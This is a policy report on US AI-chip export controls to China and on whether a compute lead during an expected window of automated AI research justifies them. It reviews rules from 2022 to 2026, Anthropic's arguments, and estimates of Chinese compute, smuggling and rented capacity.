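# Chip export controls and the critical window around automated AI research

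## Background: AI chips, the controls on them, and automated research

Since October 2022 the United States has used export controls to restrict the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. Export controls are government rules that forbid the sale of listed goods abroad or allow it only under licence. The US government wants to limit what China can do with advanced AI in its armed forces and its economy.

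Some supporters of the controls expect AI systems to take over much of the work of improving AI within a few years. They think the country with more computing power in those years could gain a lead that its rival cannot easily reverse. On this view, the controls succeed if they preserve the American advantage through those years, even if they also push China to build its own chip industry. Critics answer that the controls speed up the growth of that industry, provoke the two countries to race each other and make a war over Taiwan more likely.

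Compute is the computing power available for training and running AI systems. A side's compute edge is its usable compute divided by the other side's. The critical window is the few years around the start of automated AI research, when a compute edge would matter most if the argument about timing is right.

### What the chips do and who makes them

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training sets those numbers. A language model predicts the next piece of a text, a program measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly, and the cycle repeats over an enormous body of text. This work is almost all multiplying and adding large tables of numbers, and most of the multiplications do not depend on one another. AI chips suit it because they perform huge numbers of calculations at the same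 time, as ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains. The largest training runs link thousands of chips, so the speed of the links matters as well as the speed of each chip.

Running a finished model uses the same kind of arithmetic. The model computes with its parameters again for every few characters it produces, and the number of copies that can run at once depends on the number of chips available. Developers also need chips for experiments. Before a training run that may last months, they train many smaller models to learn which changes to the method or data help, and a laboratory with more chips can test more ideas or test them at a larger scale. An AI system that did research would therefore need compute both to run and to carry out its experiments.

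The supply of these chips depends on a few firms. Nvidia, an American company that began in 1993 with graphics chips for PC games, designs the leading ones. It turned towards AI after 2012, when researchers at the University of Toronto used its chips to build AlexNet, a program that learned to recognise what a photograph shows. Its recent product generations are, from oldest to newest, Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin. The H100, the H200 and the weaker H20 are all Hopper chips.

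Nvidia relies on other companies to manufacture its chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that The Indian Express describes as the world's largest contract chipmaker, makes the H200. TSMC depends on lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the type that the most advanced chips require. Tokyo Electron in Japan makes other essential tools. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which is fast, specialised and scarce.

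This concentration gives the US government leverage but also limits it. Washington can regulate Nvidia directly. To reach foreign firms, it uses the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export law to goods made abroad with American technology or equipment. It still needs the Dutch and Japanese governments to cooperate on chipmaking machines, and companies in both countries have money at stake. Customers in China accounted for 29% of ASML's sales in 2023, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*.

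Chip controls limit sales of finished AI chips, and tool controls limit sales of chipmaking equipment. A country can be short of chips but have plenty of equipment, or the reverse, so the distinction matters throughout this report.

### The US rules, October 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs the export rules, issued the first of the current controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, and barred Americans from supporting advanced chip plants in China. The first chip limits depended on both a chip's computing performance and the speed of its links to other chips, and Nvidia made versions of its chips for the Chinese market that complied with them. A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) tightened the limits and made computing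 performance the main test. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) revised the rules on chips and equipment again and extended them to more foreign-made goods.

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have set up a worldwide licensing system that sorted countries into tiers and covered both chips and the parameters of certain advanced models. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally rescind it until November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote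 Access* (2026), although the 2025 announcement is often mistaken for the repeal. Between the announcement and the rescission, companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied.

Policy on sales to China itself also shifted during this period. The administration halted AI chip exports to China in April 2025, then told Nvidia three months later that it could resume shipments of the H20, a chip it had designed to meet the US limits (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In December 2025, after a summit with Chinese president Xi Jinping in South Korea, Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States.

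BIS turned that decision into a rule in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for such licences with case-by-case review. The Federal Register text caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the volume that goes to customers in the United States, and requires buyers to screen out unauthorised remote users. By the end of May 2026 the administration had approved nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to a congressional committee figure reported in Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Chinese regulators held back large-scale imports, however, and The Indian Express cites a Reuters report that some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong.

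Chinese developers could also use American chips without importing them, by renting computing power in a data centre in, say, Malaysia. Lawyers call this remote access, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes its legal status as previously unsettled. Remote access and smuggling are both forms of leakage, meaning compute or capability that reaches Chinese developers despite the controls.

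On 16 November 2026, BIS filed a rule to restrict access to rented compute, and it took effect three days later. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide a large amount of compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or certain other restricted countries. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines the speed and numerical precision of a chip's arithmetic. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips at full power. The rule counts linked sites together, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer's work across them. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February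 2027, to obtain a licence. Commercial recommender systems, which suggest products or videos, are exempt.

The same rule requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the transaction.

It is uncertain how well the remote-access part of the rule will hold up. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its regulations, and it had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would have given it that authority. WilmerHale says the new rule appears to expand BIS's powers without that statute. BIS's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, which WilmerHale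 takes as a sign of disagreement inside the government. The rule is also interim and open to public comment until 19 January 2027.

On 17 November, a day after the filing, Nvidia said that it had stopped shipping Hopper data-centre chips to China, although it still had permission to do so. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* puts Nvidia's licensed sales of those chips to China in the previous quarter at $2.4 billion. Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, gave no reason for the halt. Jensen Huang, the co-founder who had lobbied hardest for sales to China, had resigned days earlier over an affair with an executive of Megaspeed, a customer under US investigation for possible diversion of chips. The board reinstated him on 23 November. A week later, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia tightens export controls ahead of CEO Jensen Huang’s Congress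 grilling*, the company announced that some foreign cloud providers would have to track the location of their chips. Because Nvidia itself chose to halt licensed Hopper sales, it could resume them without any change in the law.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new rule took effect, but settled nothing on chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* lists AI chips and export controls among the remaining disputes, and gives the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December as their expected next meeting. Their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

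Congress may now write part of the policy into law. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence act, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The Match Act, a tool control, would press allies to stop selling and servicing advanced chipmaking machines for China. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track where their processors go. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a larger role in reviewing changes to the export rules. That could make it harder for a later administration to loosen them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. None of the three had passed by 4 December.

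The AI Overwatch Act bears most closely on the argument about timing. A lead in compute that must last through a particular few years needs rules that last as long, but between April 2025 and January 2026 a single administration stopped sales of the H20, let them resume and then made it possible to sell a stronger chip.

### Automated research, its start and its speed

AI research is a cycle in which people form an idea, write code to test it, run the experiment, read the results and choose what to try next. AI systems can help at each step while people still do or direct most of the work. Automated AI research begins when AI systems do most of the work of improving AI systems.

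At that point each improvement could speed up the next, since a better model would also be a better researcher. An intelligence explosion is a period in which this feedback makes progress accelerate sharply. Automation alone does not guarantee one, because improvements may become harder to find as the easy ones run out. If that difficulty grows faster than the research effort, progress slows down again.

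In a hypothetical example, the first doubling of AI capability after automation takes twelve months on a given measure. If each later doubling takes 30% less time than the one before, four doublings take about 30 months in total. If each later doubling takes 30% more time, they take about 74 months, even though both cases start from the same system on the same day.

A timeline is an estimate of when a given AI capability, such as automated research, will arrive, and takeoff speed is how fast capability grows after that. Public debate tends to conflate the two. The International Center for Law & Economics, for example, ties the case for the controls to whether transformative AI arrives within two or three years or only after a decade or more. It contrasts Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who predicted extremely powerful AI by 2026 or 2027, with Ben Thompson, who writes the newsletter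 Stratechery and doubts that the controls will work over a longer period.

The argument for the controls depends on automated research starting early and then speeding up progress fast enough to matter before Chinese chipmaking catches up. If it began in 2028 but raised the pace of progress only modestly for ten years, China would have time to replace foreign chips with its own. Today's controls might no longer preserve any lead if it began in 2040, even if the takeoff lasted less than a year.

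Chip controls may leave China with a stronger chip industry in ten years than it would have built without them, but they can still look worthwhile if the AI contest ends in three years.

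## The argument as its proponents make it

The best-known statements of the case for controls that need only last a few years come from Dario Amodei and his company, Anthropic. Neither lays it out as a formal argument, but their essays and testimony rest on five premises:

1. Automated AI research arrives within a few years.
2. Export controls cut the compute available to Chinese developers within that time.
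3. Substitution, meaning China's replacement of foreign AI chips with its own, cannot close the gap before the critical window ends.
4. During the window, a compute edge becomes a lead in AI capability.
5. That lead is worth more than what the controls cost later.

The first four premises must all hold for the controls to work as intended. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has an 80% chance of being true if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four hold is then about 41%. A supporter can accept those odds if success would be valuable enough and failure would do little enough harm, and the fifth premise is a claim about that balance.

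| Premise | Section that tests it |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Automated research arrives soon | How dates and speed decide the verdict |
| 2. Controls cut China's compute in time | How soon controls take effect and how soon China can replace the chips |
| 3. Substitution comes too late | How soon controls take effect and how soon China can replace the chips |
| 4. A compute edge becomes a capability lead | How a compute edge could become a research lead |
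| 5. The lead is worth the cost | What a lead of one or two years would be worth (the benefit); Whether controls provoke arming and racing, and Whether controls make conflict over Taiwan more likely (the costs) |

### Amodei's essay of January 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American systems on some tasks at lower cost, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17%. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei considered whether this undermined the case for chip controls and concluded that they mattered more than before.

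Amodei argued that when training becomes more efficient, developers spend the savings on training smarter models, because those models are so valuable. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%. A method that doubles efficiency lets a developer reach 40% for $5 million. Amodei guessed that such improvements were cutting the cost of a given level of ability about fourfold a year. On this view, DeepSeek's efficiency did not reduce the number of chips a developer would need to build the most capable models.

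The research organisation RAND reached a similar conclusion a month later in *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). The paper gives the example of an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. RAND treats DeepSeek's gains as part of this fall in training costs and thinks they make it more important to keep an advantage in compute.

Amodei then forecast that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars to build, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He expected several American companies to have the chips by then. He did not know whether China would also get "millions of chips", and he described what the world would look like in each case.

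If China got the chips, the world would be bipolar, with powerful AI in both the United States and China. Amodei doubted that this balance would last because he thought China could direct more talent, money and attention to military uses, and its industrial base could then help it take a commanding lead.

If China did not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, and the world would be unipolar, at least for a time. Because AI can eventually help build smarter AI, he wrote, a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". He said it was unclear whether the unipolar world would last.

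Automated research appears in the essay only in that last step. The date of 2026 or 2027 is for AI that surpasses people at nearly everything. AI systems might take over most AI research before reaching that level, so the critical window could open earlier than the essay's date implies.

Amodei argued that export controls can cut China's compute because smuggling is harder at larger scales. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion, some of them probably smuggled. He did not count this as a failure, because he thought the controls could never have stopped purchases of that size. He argued that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, and that a million chips might be physically hard to move. He addressed intermediate cases less fully, such as one in which China has several hundred thousand good chips and a larger number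 of weak ones.

In a footnote, he addressed whether China could substitute its own chips. He argued that the AI chips of Huawei, China's leading designer, were substantially weaker than Nvidia's and that China might not be able to make enough of them. The footnote quotes *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (2025), a Wall Street Journal opinion article he wrote with Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser. In the article, they predicted AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027.

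Amodei was more explicit in February 2025, in an interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. Its editor, Jordan Schneider, raised Nvidia's main objection, that the fewer chips it sells in China, the more customers Huawei gains. Amodei answered that over 10 to 15 years this was probably correct and China would probably catch up. But he placed the critical period in 2026, 2027 "or at the latest, 2030", and called a span of 10 to 15 years "almost irrelevant".

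### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told a House committee in June 2025 that export controls had already limited China's ability to produce advanced AI chips "during a critical window in AI development", but added that their full effect would take time (Clark, 2025). In December, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic told a Senate committee that chips and the tools to make them were the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap (Chhabra, 2025).

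The longest statement of the case is Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026), a policy paper with scenarios set two years ahead, a little later than Amodei's original dates. Anthropic estimates that the best American models are at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones. It thinks the gap would be wider without smuggled chips, rented compute and distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one). Anthropic writes that if the US and its allies closed these routes, they might "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months.

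In the first scenario they do so, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and pulling away. Anthropic says this would give democracies "critical breathing room" to set rules for the most advanced systems. In the second scenario the routes stay open, Washington loosens the controls, and Chinese models trail by only a few months. China makes up for its slightly weaker models by putting them to work faster in its economy and armed forces, and Chinese companies sell cheap AI services that run on older chips across much of the world.

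The scenarios differ in chip sales, rented compute, chipmaking tools, distillation and the speed of adoption all at once, so comparing them cannot show how much of the lead would come from chip controls alone. Anthropic also does not derive the range of 12 to 24 months from its compute figures. Policy since May has combined parts of both scenarios. BIS restricted rented compute in November 2026, but sales of H200 chips to China can still be licensed.

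Anthropic explains more fully than Amodei did in 2025 how compute would turn into capability. More chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods, and those methods let a laboratory get more from the same chips. As AI systems take over more of the research, they speed up this loop. In the company's words, "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". Anthropic also rejects the idea that a shortage of chips will push Chinese laboratories to make up the difference with better methods, because finding those methods takes a great deal of compute.

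Anthropic also differs from Amodei on substitution. He had accepted that China would probably catch up in the end, but Anthropic says that little evidence suggests China's effort will threaten the American and allied lead in advanced chips, and that Beijing was investing heavily in chipmaking years before the controls began. If that is right, the controls do little harm even in the long run, and the argument about timing matters mainly if the critics are right that the controls speed up Chinese chipmaking.

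Anthropic warns that the "window of opportunity" to secure the lead, meaning the time left for policymakers to act, will not necessarily stay open for long. It suggests that 2026 may prove to have been the year of opportunity. The critical window comes afterwards, when the lead is supposed to bring its benefits. A government could miss the window of opportunity by tightening its rules too late to affect the critical window.

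The quality of Chinese models today is not enough to judge any of this. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra asks where China would be if it had the chips as well as the talent and the energy. That is the right comparison for the second premise, but it is hard to make because nobody can observe a China with unrestricted access to chips.

### A lasting advantage or breathing room

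Supporters make two claims about what a lead would achieve. The stronger is that a temporary lead in the critical window becomes a lasting advantage. The weaker is that the lead gives the United States and its allies time to set rules, test their systems and negotiate, even if China catches up afterwards.

The "durable advantage" passage of Amodei's 2025 essay states the strong version as a possibility. A year and a half later, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a nation three years behind a rival with powerful AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines of the Second World War. Yet he had said in the ChinaTalk interview that a gap of more than two years was not feasible, and the top of Anthropic's range is 24 months. The comparison therefore describes a longer lag than either expects the controls to produce. Faster progress might make a two-year lag in 2028 as serious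 as a three-year lag would have been earlier, but a supporter would have to show that.

Amodei set out the weak version in the same interview. If the United States were two years ahead, he said, it might spend six months of that time making its own systems safe and still be ahead. If the two countries were level, each would have reason to push on regardless of danger, and opponents of any American safety law would object that China would overtake. He did not think a plan to crush the adversary would work. He expected the world to eventually need some form of international governance of AI, and he wanted the United States to negotiate it from strength. Anthropic similarly argues in its paper that a neck-and-neck race would press companies to skip safety tests before release and make governments reluctant to regulate.

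In the strong version of the argument, the United States uses its lead to get further ahead, while in the weak version it uses part of the lead to proceed more cautiously. Suppose the lead is 12 months and American developers slow down enough to reach some dangerous level of capability a year later than they otherwise would. If Chinese developers keep to their own schedule, the lead is gone. If they depend heavily on distilling American models, slower American progress would slow them too, and some of the lead would remain.

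By September 2026 Amodei was asking for a slowdown on roughly this scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that progress had sped up drastically since about that summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. He thought that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that he also acknowledges that the American lead over China constrains how far democracies can slow down.

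In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation with "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without people setting the pace. He still wanted the United States to maintain its export controls while seeking cooperation with China on safety. The strong version of the argument relies on AI improving AI to make a short lead last, a process Amodei now wants the law to restrain. His recent case for the controls is mostly the weak version.

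Anthropic denies that the competition has a finish line. The company writes that calling it a race can give the false impression that one side will "conclusively secure victory", when both will keep competing for advantage. But the same paper describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which a compute lead becomes a durable lead in AI, so the company has not entirely given up the strong version of the argument.

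The denial bears on the fifth premise. Amodei could call Chinese catch-up in 10 to 15 years almost irrelevant because he expected the period that mattered to end by 2030. If the contest continues through the 2030s, a stronger Chinese chip industry would be a real disadvantage to the United States, unless the earlier lead had grown too large for it to matter. Anyone who believes only in breathing room has to weigh that disadvantage.

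### Supporters outside Anthropic

Barath Harithas wrote *Securing the AGI Laurel* for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He treats the controls as a way to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does. AGI usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. Harithas says strategic planners think the first country to reach it will dominate for a century.

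But his timetable is awkward for the argument. Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million. He thought these totals mattered less than whether China could gather enough for one laboratory to keep up. China could probably already match the largest American training clusters of the time, of about 100,000 chips, and might keep pace as clusters grew to several hundred thousand. It could use smuggled chips, weaker chips made for the Chinese market and domestic ones. He expected this mix to fall short only when a single model needed millions of chips, perhaps by 2030.

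On that account, controls would do little to hold back China's best laboratory if automated research began in 2027, but much more if it began in 2030. But Harithas may give too little weight to national chip totals. Automated research needs chips for more than training the largest model, and a country that put most of its good chips into one training run would have few left for the other work.

The Asia Society, a New York-based organisation, published another version of the argument in 2026 that does not depend on an intelligence explosion. Its "critical window" is a period in the growth of China's own industry, when the controls forced Chinese firms to use inferior chips just as demand for AI was taking off. In this account, the chips matter because companies need them to serve customers. Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, had to cap new sign-ups for its coding product at 20% of their earlier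 daily level after demand overwhelmed its servers. The article recommends keeping the controls until American chips, software and AI services are embedded in world markets.

This market version does not need the first premise, since ordinary commercial AI is enough for it. But it relies more heavily on the third, because a lead in market share could take many years to become secure, and Chinese chipmakers would be improving all that time. The article responds that the controls did not create Beijing's wish for self-sufficiency, which dates from 2014 or earlier. It criticises Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, who wants to lift the controls on memory chips altogether and limit the rest to the most advanced technology.

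### What each side stands to gain

Anthropic has a commercial interest in its own advice. In a September 2026 essay, Amodei again asked Washington to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and rented compute. Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that China's commerce ministry called the essay proof of an American pursuit of "technological hegemony". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, which anyone can download and run. Tighter controls and the action against distillation that Anthropic wants would both weaken those competitors. Anthropic also needs chips, and according to the Asia Society article, Chinese and American designs compete for the same production lines at TSMC.

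Some of Anthropic's choices have cost it business. Chhabra told the Senate that in September 2025 Anthropic became the only leading AI company to refuse service to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities headquartered in China or other restricted regions. That makes the argument harder to dismiss as salesmanship, though a company can both believe its argument and profit from it.

Nvidia has the opposite interest, since the controls cost it sales in China. It argues that selling to Chinese developers keeps them from turning to Huawei, so its commercial interest matches its account of the national interest. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that Amodei compared selling H200 chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea while the administration was clearing those sales. The US government, which regulates such sales,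 also has a financial interest in approving them because it receives 25% of the proceeds.

Statements from China need the same care. Anthropic relies on executives at Chinese AI companies who say a shortage of compute is holding them back, and it suspects officials and state media of calling the controls futile to sway American policy. The executives want American chips, and admitting that the controls hurt gives Washington a reason to keep the controls, so they are speaking against their own interest. But they may be trying to persuade Beijing, which has held back large-scale imports, to let more chips in.

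## How soon controls take effect and how soon China can replace the chips

The argument works only if the controls reduce China's compute before the critical window opens and Chinese chipmakers cannot make up the loss by then.

Sceptics argue that new export controls will fail whether automated AI research arrives soon or much later. If it arrives within two or three years, the controls will come too late, because the factories that will supply the chips already exist or are under construction. If it takes ten years or more, the controls will be futile, because China will have built its own chip industry by then. In the meantime, sceptics expect chips to go to whoever can make the most money from them, so a ban would work like a tax, making chips more expensive in China without keeping them out.

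Supporters reply that this argument leaves out every timeline in between. They also point out that controls on chips, memory and chipmaking machines each take a different amount of time to work.

### How long each control takes to work

A ban on finished chips works fastest. A Chinese company needs very roughly 6 to 12 months to obtain and install a large order, and another 6 to 18 months to develop and train a model on the chips. Losing the order leaves the company with less compute than it would otherwise have within about a year, and affects its new models after one to two and a half years. Its customers may notice sooner, because the company could have run existing models on the new chips as soon as it installed them.

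The ban does not affect chips that are already running. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the US government tightened its guidance on chips bought by the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, but neither required data centres to switch off the chips they had nor cut off servicing. Such chips stay useful for years. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, found that developers had used recent generations to train leading models for about four years.

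But old chips make up a smaller share of the world's compute each year because chip output is growing so fast. Analysts often measure compute in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same processing power on paper. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI, expects Nvidia alone to ship 23 million H100 equivalents in 2026. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon together sold about 20 million from 2022 to the end of 2025, according to King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026). A country that kept all its chips but received no new ones in 2026 would lose about half its share of the world's compute that year.

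The control on high-bandwidth memory took longer to work. When the United States restricted sales of this memory to China in December 2024, Chinese companies had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million AI chips. Epoch AI expects them to use up that stock in 2026, a delay of about two years.

Tool controls are slower still. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, dates them from 2019, three years before the chip controls. They kept China from buying ASML's extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, went on using older machines and exposed each layer of a chip several times to get finer detail. This is slower and spoils more chips, but in 2022 SMIC produced chips of the "7-nanometre" generation that way, well beyond what experts had thought possible, according to CSIS. (A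 smaller number of nanometres means a newer generation with more densely packed transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic.)

Epoch AI finds that SMIC's best process in mass production is still in the 7-nanometre class and fits about half as many transistors into a given area as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's Rubin chips. Nvidia last used a 7-nanometre process for an AI chip in 2020. A restriction from 2019 is therefore still holding back Chinese AI chips in 2026, probably more than it did at first.

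A new tool control would follow a similar course. Chinese factories would keep the machines they have, and the control would limit them when they tried to expand or move to the next generation. New factories also take years to reach production. TSMC announced its first Arizona plant in May 2020 and needed more than four years to reach volume production there. If Congress passes the Match Act this winter, it might start to reduce China's chip output towards the end of the decade and affect Chinese models a year or two after that.

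These delays resolve part of the sceptics' dilemma. Controls on finished chips and rented compute can still make a difference by 2028, and the older tool controls already do. But a tool control adopted now would come too late if automated research begins in 2028, and the Match Act is unlikely to help much even if that research begins in 2029 or 2030.

If AI timelines are long, the effect of the controls depends heavily on when China can build its own EUV machines. Epoch AI does not expect these to matter until after 2030, and some supporters of the controls think they could take until well into the 2030s. CSIS relayed reports that Huawei was testing a prototype and aimed to make 5-nanometre chips in 2026 and large volumes in 2027, but SMIC's position in 2026 suggests that this schedule has slipped. Even so, the sceptics' case is stronger for long timelines, because a decade of heavy state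 spending could overcome a barrier that has held for seven years.

### How large the gap is

Anthropic wrote in its 2028 paper that Huawei would produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those numbers match McGuire's (2025) calculation in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire multiplied the processing power of each future chip, as given in the two companies' announced plans, by the number he expected each company to make. He assumed that Nvidia made 4.5 million chips in 2025 and would make 50% more in each of the next two years.

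He ran two cases for Huawei. In the median case, it made 400,000 chips in 2025, one million in 2026 and two million in 2027. In the high case, he doubled all three numbers, putting them well above any public estimate at the time. Anthropic quoted the 4% and 2% from the high case, which is more favorable to Huawei. In the median case, the figure starts below 3% and falls to 1% by 2027.

Huawei's share falls in both cases even though the number of chips it makes at least doubles each year. McGuire estimated that Nvidia's best chip was five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025, and he expected the gap to grow to 17 times by the second half of 2027. Huawei's main new chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, has less processing power than its predecessor, the Ascend 910C. McGuire thought this might mean that SMIC was struggling to make the older design in large numbers.

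Newer estimates support the 4% figure but not McGuire's median case. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025, which matches McGuire's high case, and expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026, halfway between his median and high cases. It estimates that the 2026 chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, a little under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Under its most generous assumptions, the share is still only 6%.

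Epoch AI based its estimate on the supply of memory. It assigns 750,000 of the 1.5 million chips to a version that uses slower memory, 430,000 to stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, 80,000 to further smuggled memory and only 240,000 to Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Without the foreign memory and the slower substitute, Huawei's output would stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

These comparisons leave out Google's and Amazon's own chips, which would widen the gap, and the smaller Chinese designers, which would narrow it slightly. They also use processing power on paper, and Huawei's weaker software probably makes its chips perform worse in practice. On the other hand, running a finished model often depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory. By that measure, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output from Chinese-made memory to rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

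Anthropic also wrote that America would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector if Washington tightened its restrictions. This figure is harder to check because Anthropic credited it to "one study" that it did not name. Without the study's method, a reader cannot tell whether the figure compares the chips added in one year or each side's total compute.

That distinction can make the answer several times larger or smaller. IFP counted only chips made in 2026 and estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would get 21 to 49 times as much new compute as China. The range is wide because Nvidia's Blackwell chips run much faster at lower precision, and nobody knew how much American laboratories would use that capability. IFP thought unlimited sales of H200 chips could shrink the advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times.

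ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives the most complete count of the compute China already has. It adds up every source of chips ChinaTalk could find and estimates a total of 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

| Source of compute | Estimate (H100 equivalents) | Range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
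| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese designers | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Compute rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

ChinaTalk gives 90% ranges for the total and for every source except rented compute, for which it gives a range without a confidence level. The low and high ends of the total range are the sums of the low and high ends of the four source ranges. If the range for rented compute is also a 90% range, the true 90% range for the total is narrower, unless all four estimates are wrong in the same direction.

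A companion ChinaTalk article with the same title also reached 2.8 million, working backwards from the compute that China's models would need for training and for serving users. The agreement is encouraging, but it depends on the assumption, based partly on conversations, that only 20% of the fleet is in use at any time. The calculation divides a minimum of about 558,000 H100 equivalents by that share, so at 30% the answer would be about 1.9 million.

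If ChinaTalk's central estimate is right, the rest of the world had roughly 18 million of the 20 million American-designed H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, between six and seven times as much as China could use. Adding the output that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia and Huawei in 2026, and assuming China gets nothing else, raises the ratio to about 11 to 1. Anthropic gives the same figure, though nothing shows that its study calculated it this way. The real ratio at the end of 2026 will differ because this calculation ignores other chip designers, new smuggling and licensed sales, and counts every non-Chinese chip as American.

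McGuire calculated the effect of licensed sales of three million Nvidia H200s to China in 2026. Because an H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, those sales would have doubled China's total compute in a year. Actual sales were far lower, because Beijing held back imports and Washington approved fewer than a million chips. This is fairly good evidence for the second premise. A US decision about finished chips can change China's compute by a factor of two within a year or so, and no decision about chipmaking machines could do so that quickly.

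### Smuggled chips and rented compute

About half of the compute in ChinaTalk's count reached Chinese developers through smuggling or renting, though the estimates for both are very uncertain. Leakage also includes distillation, which transfers capabilities without transferring any chips.

The Center for a New American Security, the Washington think tank that published Egan's paper, estimated that a median of 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a 90% range from about 17,500 to 780,000. ChinaTalk used a similar simulation, which draws each uncertain quantity at random many thousands of times and looks at the spread of totals, to estimate a median of 240,000 H100 equivalents for 2025. It raised that median by 30%, to 312,000, after news that executives of the server maker Supermicro faced charges over a $2.6 billion scheme. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which cases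 have been discovered so far.

Smuggled chips may also be less useful than the same number of legally bought ones. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia would not service a large cluster of them, and it is unclear how well other engineers could keep one running.

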